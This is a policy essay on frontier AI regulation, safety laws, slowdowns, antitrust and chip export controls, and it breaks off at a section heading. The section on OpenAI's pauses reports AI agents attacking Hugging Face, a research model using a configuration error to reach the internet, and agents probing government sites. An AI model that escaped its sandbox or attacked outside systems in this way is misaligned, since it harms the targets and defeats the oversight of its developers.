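The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers must document these models, with some exemptions for open-weight ones. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Commission has been able to fine violators since August 2026, and it can order a model off the EU market.

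California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

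New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The public has no right to see those reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must also register with a new state office, which opened its portal in November. The attorney general has since set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

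| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue for the heaviest duties | no threshold | $500 million | $500 million |
| Approval before release | no | no | no |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

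For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine under the American laws would hardly matter to such a company, so those laws depend more on publicity and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with regulators.

In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, the first US law to require yearly outside audits of large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company that promises little can therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot, which gives a developer in a close race a reason to promise less.

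The compute thresholds tend to apply to the leader first. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is a third of the European threshold and about 3 percent of the American one. Better algorithms also help followers stay below the thresholds. If a leader trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the compute needed to match its performance halves every eight months, a follower will need only 7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later, which the state laws do not cover.

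The revenue threshold has a different gap, because a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on research but sells nothing has only the lighter duties, however capable its models are. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but its amendments replaced that definition with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, would close the gap by covering developers whose models exceed 10^25 FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

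### What compliance costs

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, or about a month on 100,000 H100 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $140 million, not including salaries, failed runs and experiments. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would exceed $1 billion by 2027.

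Estimates of compliance costs are scarcer, and the most detailed official one concerns other parts of the AI Act. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues examined "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. They estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Frontier safety testing is harder and requires more expensive staff, but even ten times the upper setup estimate would be less than 3 percent of the cost of the training run above.

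A hypothetical example shows how paperwork and delay affect companies of different sizes. Suppose compliance takes 30 specialists who cost $500,000 each, and a new model raises a company's revenue by 10 percent.

| Yearly revenue | Compliance team, per year | One month's delay to a new model |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $15 million (3% of revenue) | $4 million (0.8%) |
| $50 billion | $15 million (0.03%) | $417 million (0.8%) |

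The small company would accept a month's delay to avoid the paperwork, while the large one would hire several more teams to release its model a week earlier. A law that mostly requires paperwork therefore favours large developers, though only slightly at these company sizes. Slow approval mainly hurts the developer with the most valuable new model. Neither figure includes the strategic value of being first, which could be far larger.

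### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, calls for four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
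2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord has no legal force and adds no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already followed several of its recommendations. Complying therefore adds little to their costs and has almost no effect on the distance between them. A company that ignored the Accord to get ahead would risk only embarrassment if it were found out.

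The Accord could matter more later, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and the text mentions that governments might one day turn the measures into law. If that happens, six large companies will have written rules that their smaller rivals must follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

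### Amodei's five principles

Two months later Amodei proposed that Congress go much further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
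2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would get "roughly employee-like access" to each company's safety practices.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
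5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle goes further than Amodei's June proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft. In November he extended that power to training and internal use. A leading developer whose model failed the tests could have kept using it for research under the June proposal, but could lose that advantage under the November one.

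Embedded evaluators do not delay anything by themselves. Their job, as Amodei first described it in September, is to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess both its training process and its finished models. He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and has since begun working with some.

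Inspectors are useful in a race mainly because, as Fudenberg and Koh pointed out, they can see progress that a company hides from its rivals. But they would also learn every company's research secrets, and if they talked or changed employers, they would help followers catch up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that such evaluators could stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for a job at the company, while those paid the full amount would depend on people who had invested in it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

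Aviation gives some support to that worry. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. However, METR has published findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic, such as the one about its early-warning threshold, though METR worked there by invitation. Karpf wants the government to require such supervision and back it with heavy fines, which is close to what Amodei proposed in November.

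### Federal or state law

Congress could override state AI laws with its own, which lawyers call preemption. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws so that companies would not face "50 discordant" sets of rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed the Great American AI Act, which would require audits of the frontier companies twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

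Compliance costs are still a weak argument for preemption at the frontier. The usual argument is that fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one, and that small companies can least afford it, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the definitions and requirements in California, New York and Illinois nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard. The argument would become stronger if states set different limits on research, as SB 27 would in California.

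Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, shares Amodei's view that federal law should let states go further. He argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that several legislatures working in parallel will find solutions that a single regulator would miss. DuckDuckGo is a small rival to Google, so his view is some evidence against the claim that a patchwork mainly protects large companies.

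The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law described preemption of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors it would need. If Congress suspended state laws first and set up the federal system later, developers would have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now.

Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised a comprehensive bill. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto anything they pass. Unless Republicans join them in large numbers, state law will probably remain the only binding American law on frontier models for some time.

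### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the classic reason to distrust rules that an industry requests. It argues that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for the industry's benefit. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they pay for lobbyists and experts. The cost falls on millions of customers who each lose too little to organise. Established companies particularly want control over who may enter the market. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

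Critics inside the industry accuse Anthropic of trying the same thing. Sacks wrote in October 2025 that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said a month later that people were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks he supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as making every company adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already performs. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can be profitable even if the rule also raises costs for the company that proposed it.

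One reply is that the laws exempt small companies. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to write a safety framework for California or New York. Another reply is that small companies cannot afford to train frontier models anyway. A single training run of the size these laws cover costs over $100 million, so rules that add a few percent to that cost will rarely be what keeps a newcomer out.

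Both replies work better for start-ups than for the companies just behind the leader. A follower with $600 million in revenue has the same duties as a leader with $50 billion, and may not yet have a safety department. A strict licence could also stop a newcomer that had found a much cheaper way to train and so was no longer kept out by the cost of computing power.

In New York, companies used their influence to weaken AI regulation, which does not fit a simple account of capture through strict rules. The state's legislature passed a requirement for outside audits, then dropped it after months of negotiation in which the industry had a strong influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Accounts conflict on which companies lobbied to weaken regulation. The Taiwanese news article *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic,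 Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year before supporting it, while Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass it.

Karpf also goes too far in saying that Amodei wants to let the industry regulate itself. Three months before Karpf wrote, Amodei had proposed giving the government the power to block models, and in November he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Several of his proposals would hurt a leader more than its followers, especially the power to stop internal use and the waiting period. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would do better to ask for release tests and paperwork.

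Regulatory capture is easiest, and hardest to see, in the details of the rules. Whoever decides which tests count, who may perform them and which safeguards are good enough can write one company's methods into the rules. Companies at the frontier know the most about all three, so any regulator will depend on them to some extent.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on whether such laws concentrate a market comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on May 25, 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as companies that place ads or count visitors. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018 and recorded which suppliers each site connected to when someone visited from the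 EU.

Shortly after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. The study measured concentration by adding the squares of the suppliers' market shares. For example, three suppliers with a third each give 0.33, while shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent give 0.375, about 13 percent more. Most of the rise came from suppliers that handle personal data, and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook.

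By the end of 2018, websites were using as many suppliers as before, and the overall rise in concentration had disappeared. The rise lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The evidence mostly compares websites before and after the deadline, so other events that spring may have contributed. But a sudden drop in supplier use at the deadline, strongest where the law applied most directly, is hard to explain without the law.

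Part of this mechanism could apply to AI. A website can be liable for what its suppliers do with personal data, so a well-known supplier is a safer choice than an unknown one. A bank that builds its services on an AI model might similarly prefer a developer with a large legal department, especially if a regulator could take the model off the market. The largest developers would then have more revenue to spend on chips.

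Other parts of the comparison apply poorly to AI. The GDPR covers suppliers of almost any size, whereas the frontier laws exempt small developers. A company that relies on one AI model also cannot drop it as easily as a website can drop one of its many suppliers. The study measured market share, not who had the best technology. It suggests that concentration could plausibly rise for a time after a new AI law, particularly around a deadline, but it provides little evidence about whether the leading developer would extend its lead.

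### Who gets approved first

Once developers need permission to release a model, the regulator's timetable can determine the order in which they release. Suppose one agency tests one model at a time, each test takes six weeks, and three companies submit models within a week of one another. If the agency tests them in order of arrival, the first company can release after six weeks, the second after 12 and the third after 18, so a lead of a few days becomes a lead of six weeks. If the agency starts with the third company's model, for a good reason or a bad one, that company can release first.

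In medicine, a faster review has let a follower overtake a leader. In August 2014 the drug company Amgen asked the US Food and Drug Administration to approve a new type of cholesterol drug. Its rivals Sanofi and Regeneron applied about three months later, but they had paid $67.5 million for a voucher that legally entitled them to a faster review. The agency approved their drug on July 24, 2015, and Amgen's on August 27. Leads among American AI companies are so short that a month's difference would often be enough to change who leads the market.

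A shortage of testers would make the queue longer. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois SB 315 Is Effectively Law* argues that there are not yet enough of the independent auditors the state requires. Licensing many private evaluators would shorten the wait, which is one reason Amodei suggested it as an alternative to a government agency. But evaluators who compete for customers have a reason to be quick and lenient, and a large company could book the best ones in advance.

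A regulator could also collect applications for a month and decide them all on the same day. That would remove any release lead of less than a month, and much of the reason to rush a model into the queue. A deadline for decisions would limit an agency's ability to favour one developer by delaying another. But if the agency had to approve any model it hadn't finished testing by then, it would let through the hardest cases, which are usually the leader's. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process", and his June essay called for protection against political favouritism. Neither proposal specifies how an agency should order its queue.

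### Approval for open-weight models

Open-weight developers would have more trouble getting approval than closed ones with equally capable models. A closed developer can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once a developer has published the weights, other people can copy them and train the safeguards away, and no government can recall every copy. A careful regulator would therefore have to test what the model could do without its safeguards, and might reject an open-weight model even if it had approved a closed one with the same abilities.

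This would effectively cap the capability of open-weight models, but not of closed ones. A follower that normally releases its weights could match the leader's model and still be unable to release its own that way. It could sell access instead, but it would lose the users who want to run and modify the model themselves, and it would need many more chips to serve its customers. The leader would have the market for the most capable models to itself for longer.

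The EU exempts open-weight models from some paperwork, but not from the duties for models with systemic risk. In California and New York, a developer that gives its models away may earn too little to face the heaviest duties. Anthropic's June proposal might still cover such a developer because of what it spends on research.

Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, which limits what an American approval rule could achieve. The US government could stop American cloud companies from hosting an unapproved model, and many businesses would then avoid it, but the government could not stop people in other countries from downloading the weights. American open-weight developers would have to wait for approval while their Chinese competitors published freely. The rule might therefore protect closed American companies from domestic followers but barely affect foreign ones.

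## When one company or one country slows down alone

A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and so does a country whose rules apply only within its borders. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the second half of 2026, although no law required it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI slowed down first, after its agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. In early August it paused some work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On August 18 it also paused some training of its newest models, citing both the attack and the Astra results in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will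 act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then barred internet access and set teams of agents to find ways out of their test environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the pause as 11 days, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to September 25, which would make the pause six days long. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23.

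Anthropic's delay is longer, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists the company's other sacrifices. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running models) to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved, and limited its own use of one model until after further testing.

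Unless Anthropic extends the delay, it should lose less than six weeks on net, because smaller experiments continue. Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one pretraining run and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose a sham. Evaluators with employee-like access could answer the question by checking the training schedule.

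### What has happened to the lead so far

The other developers were not obliged to wait, since the White House Accord does not limit speed. Karpf notes that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, had responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but the essay did not bind him to anything. Google kept updating its Gemini models, and OpenAI kept up frequent releases.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first that month, so Anthropic led at least one public ranking when it announced its delay.

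That ranking cannot show how far the delay set Anthropic back, because Anthropic trained all these models before the delay. A training run that starts in January instead of November affects products only months later. Even then, the effect may be too small to see. Progress on Epoch's index runs at 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, while the margin of error for a single model can span seven points. Any setback would also appear first in the models Anthropic uses internally, which outsiders cannot rank.

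Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI won't help much either. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, estimates that OpenAI's safety problems this autumn slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay. If so, the two leaders slowed roughly together, and a fair test would need a rival that kept going at full speed.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so investors at least did not punish the company. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and a share price can move for many reasons in one day.

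### Why the companies do not simply agree

Both companies say they want the whole industry to slow down. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). If there were an agreement to slow down, neither company would have to fear losing its place. But Amodei wrote that same month that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

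The obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, which bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". According to the legal publication Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up markets, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare considers an agreement among frontier companies to pause development a hard case. Customers would get better models later, which is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent.

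Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI companies that agreed on a pace because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. If they lost, they could be fined and have to pay customers three times the damage, and in criminal cases their executives could go to prison.

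*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a September complaint by four consumers who allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) agreed to slow AI. They base their case on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

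The complaint will be hard to prove, because the plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement. Companies that separately decide to do the same thing have not broken Section 1. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, which competitors may generally do together. So each company can slow down by itself, and all of them can lobby for a legal limit on the pace of development and obey it, but they cannot safely agree on a pace among themselves.

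Companies have few ways to find out in advance what is legal. The Mercatus Center notes that federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and did not ask for comments on new ones until February 2026. An official opinion on a particular plan often takes months, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. That is longer than either company's delay. Another law protects registered joint research, but it generally requires formal contracts that don't suit fast-moving safety work.

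Uncertainty about competition law may affect joint testing as well as agreements on speed. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that competition law may discourage joint tests of unreleased ones. But a company can also use the law as an excuse not to cooperate, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its legal concern is real.

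### Who an exemption would protect

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, offers a narrower exemption. It would permit agreements to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if their "exclusive purpose" is to reduce certain security risks. The bill would not require a slowdown, so a developer that preferred to race could stay out.

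It would be hard to prove that safety was the "exclusive purpose" of an agreement to slow down, because slowing down can also be profitable. Suppose a new generation of models costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until the next one replaces it. If competition forces a company to replace it every four months, the company loses $1 billion on each generation. If all companies agree to wait eight months, it makes $3 billion on each. Companies sincerely concerned about safety could therefore agree on the same schedule as a cartel.

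The Trump administration calls the request for everyone to slow down "moat-digging", accusing the leading developers of wanting to keep others out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf points out that the company making the request is the one winning the race.

A pact that only slowed its members would do little to protect their lead, however, because outsiders could continue at full speed and catch up. It would protect them if it also held followers back, for instance by setting rules on who may buy access to the best models or which safety tests cloud companies must require. Members would also learn each other's plans at regular meetings about pace, which would make it easier to keep prices up. An antitrust exemption could therefore cover speed and safety but exclude prices, customers and supplies. It could also be open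 to any developer, expire after a year or two and require an official to attend the meetings.

US law already has a model for coordination between companies. The Defense Production Act lets them make voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises, and following these agreements gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

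Some lawyers doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented its contributors with the view that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. Even if that is right, a company might have to litigate for years to prove it. A binding speed limit would avoid most of this problem because the government would set the pace, so companies would not need to agree on one.

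### Whether national rules hand the lead to China

A binding American limit would stop American companies from overtaking one another while they wait, but it would not bind Chinese companies. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Condon reports that Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes" at home. Trump said critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Amodei shares part of this worry about China, which is one of his reasons for rejecting a complete halt.

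The objection applies much more to a national rule than to one company's delay. A country's lead depends on its best developer, so if Anthropic waits, the United States falls back only as far as its next-best company. If that company is two months behind, the country loses at most two months, however long Anthropic waits. A national rule slows all American developers. If they worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, the eight-month American lead over DeepSeek's model that CAISI estimated would be gone in 16 months.

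The usual reply is that the United States can give up some of its lead and still stay ahead. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, mainly controls on chips. Amodei estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months, so a six-week national delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it. Trump's claim that the lead is large supports this argument more than his own. The case against any delay is strongest if the lead is only a month or two, as some measures of Kimi K3 suggest.

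Another reply is to make the rule depend on what rivals do. Suppose a law halves the speed of American developers while the best Chinese model is more than four months behind, and lifts the limit once the lag falls to four months. If the lag starts at eight months, the limit would last eight months, during which American companies would make four months' worth of progress. The country would give up four months of its lead to get four extra months for safety work.

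The lag is hard to measure. The two indexes put Kimi K3's lag on either side of four months, so the choice of index would have decided whether the limit applied. American companies would have reason to favour the index that showed the smaller gap. Chinese developers could withhold their best models and seem further behind than they were, which would keep the limit on their American rivals. A government that relied on such a rule would need intelligence about unreleased models as well as public tests.

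Chinese views on a slowdown differ. In September, Xi agreed to share information and coordinate on safety, but not to limit speed. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, have gone further by signing a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Their signatures show that the idea has respected supporters in China, but they don't commit the government or any company, so they are not a reason to expect Chinese developers to slow down if American ones do.

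### When a leader can afford to wait

RogerDearnaley, commenting on Anthropic's delay, describes how a leader might decide whether to slow down. Suppose the leader believes that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if it gets there first and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping altogether would then lower the chance of a good outcome, but a limited delay may raise it, because the leader can make its own system safer without giving up first place.

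Let *p* be the chance of a good outcome if the leader stays ahead without a delay, and *r* the chance if a rival wins. A delay adds *g* to the first chance but carries a risk *q* of losing the lead. For simplicity, assume the leader would be certain to win without it. The delay is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*)(*p* + *g*) + *qr* > *p*,

which is the same as

*q* < *g* / (*p* − *r* + *g*).

| Good outcome if leader wins | Good outcome if rival wins | Gain from the delay | Highest acceptable risk of losing the lead |
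|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 2 points | 9% |
| 80% | 60% | 5 points | 20% |
| 80% | 75% | 5 points | 50% |
| 99% | 60% | 1 point | 2.5% |

A leader that trusts its rivals can give up much more of its lead than one that does not. The last row of the table describes a developer that believes it is almost perfectly safe and its rivals are reckless. This developer will hardly wait, and if it is wrong about its own safety, this is the most dangerous case in the table.

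How long the leader can wait also depends on how well it knows its lead. If the lead is equally likely to be anything from one to five months, a six-week delay loses it about 10 percent of the time, which is acceptable in the second row. A three-month delay loses it half the time, and with the same 80 and 60 percent, the delay would have to remove all the remaining danger to break even. This suggests that, with the leads that American companies have over one another, a leader can wait weeks, but it can't wait many months unless its rivals wait too.

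Publishing the safety research reduces the downside of waiting. If rivals adopt it and become safer by the same five points, the acceptable risk in the second row rises from 20 to 25 percent. Spending the time on security, as Anthropic says it is doing, also helps, because a leader whose weights are stolen loses its lead over the thief even if it never slowed down.

Rivals might also follow the leader's example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He thinks this works best when the company setting the example is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can also set an example from second place, and that by racing to lead, it draws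 others into racing for superintelligence.

The events of 2026 provide little evidence that one company's delay leads others to match it. OpenAI slowed down months before Anthropic did, and its own accidents gave it enough reason to. A better test will come if Anthropic extends its delay past January, because its rivals will then have to decide whether to wait too or try to pass it.

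## Export controls, model theft and distillation

A government can also protect a lead by holding back rivals abroad. The United States limits the AI chips that China can buy, and American developers try to stop rivals from copying or stealing their models.

| How a follower catches up | What it gains | What a government can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | the means to train models, run experiments and serve customers | license exports of chips and of the machines that make them |
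| Published research | methods, often months after their discovery | very little, short of restricting publication |
| Hired staff | unpublished methods and practical skill | restrict visas, prosecute theft of trade secrets |
| Distillation | part of a model's ability, learned from its answers | bar some customers, help developers detect copying |
| Stolen weights | the whole model | require better security, catch spies |

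Chips are the easiest input to control because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan and depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Hiring is harder to control and may matter less for China than people assume. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025) that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

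### Chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the first broad controls in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as its H100 but exchanges data at less than half the rate. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so the H800 needed a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's calculating speed but faster memory, which made it good for running models but poor for training them.

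The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it began to license sales of the H200, which calculates nearly seven times as fast, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

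Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Much of the resistance to the shipments came from Beijing. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but they had to keep most of their American allowances, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

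Until that month, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. It quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

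A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

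"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of top speed, they would take more than ten years to do a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about five months to repeat the final run of DeepSeek-V3. The limit therefore rules out frontier training at any one site but still allows useful work. It also covers sites that share work over a network, but a company could rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected sites.

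### Three bills in the defence package

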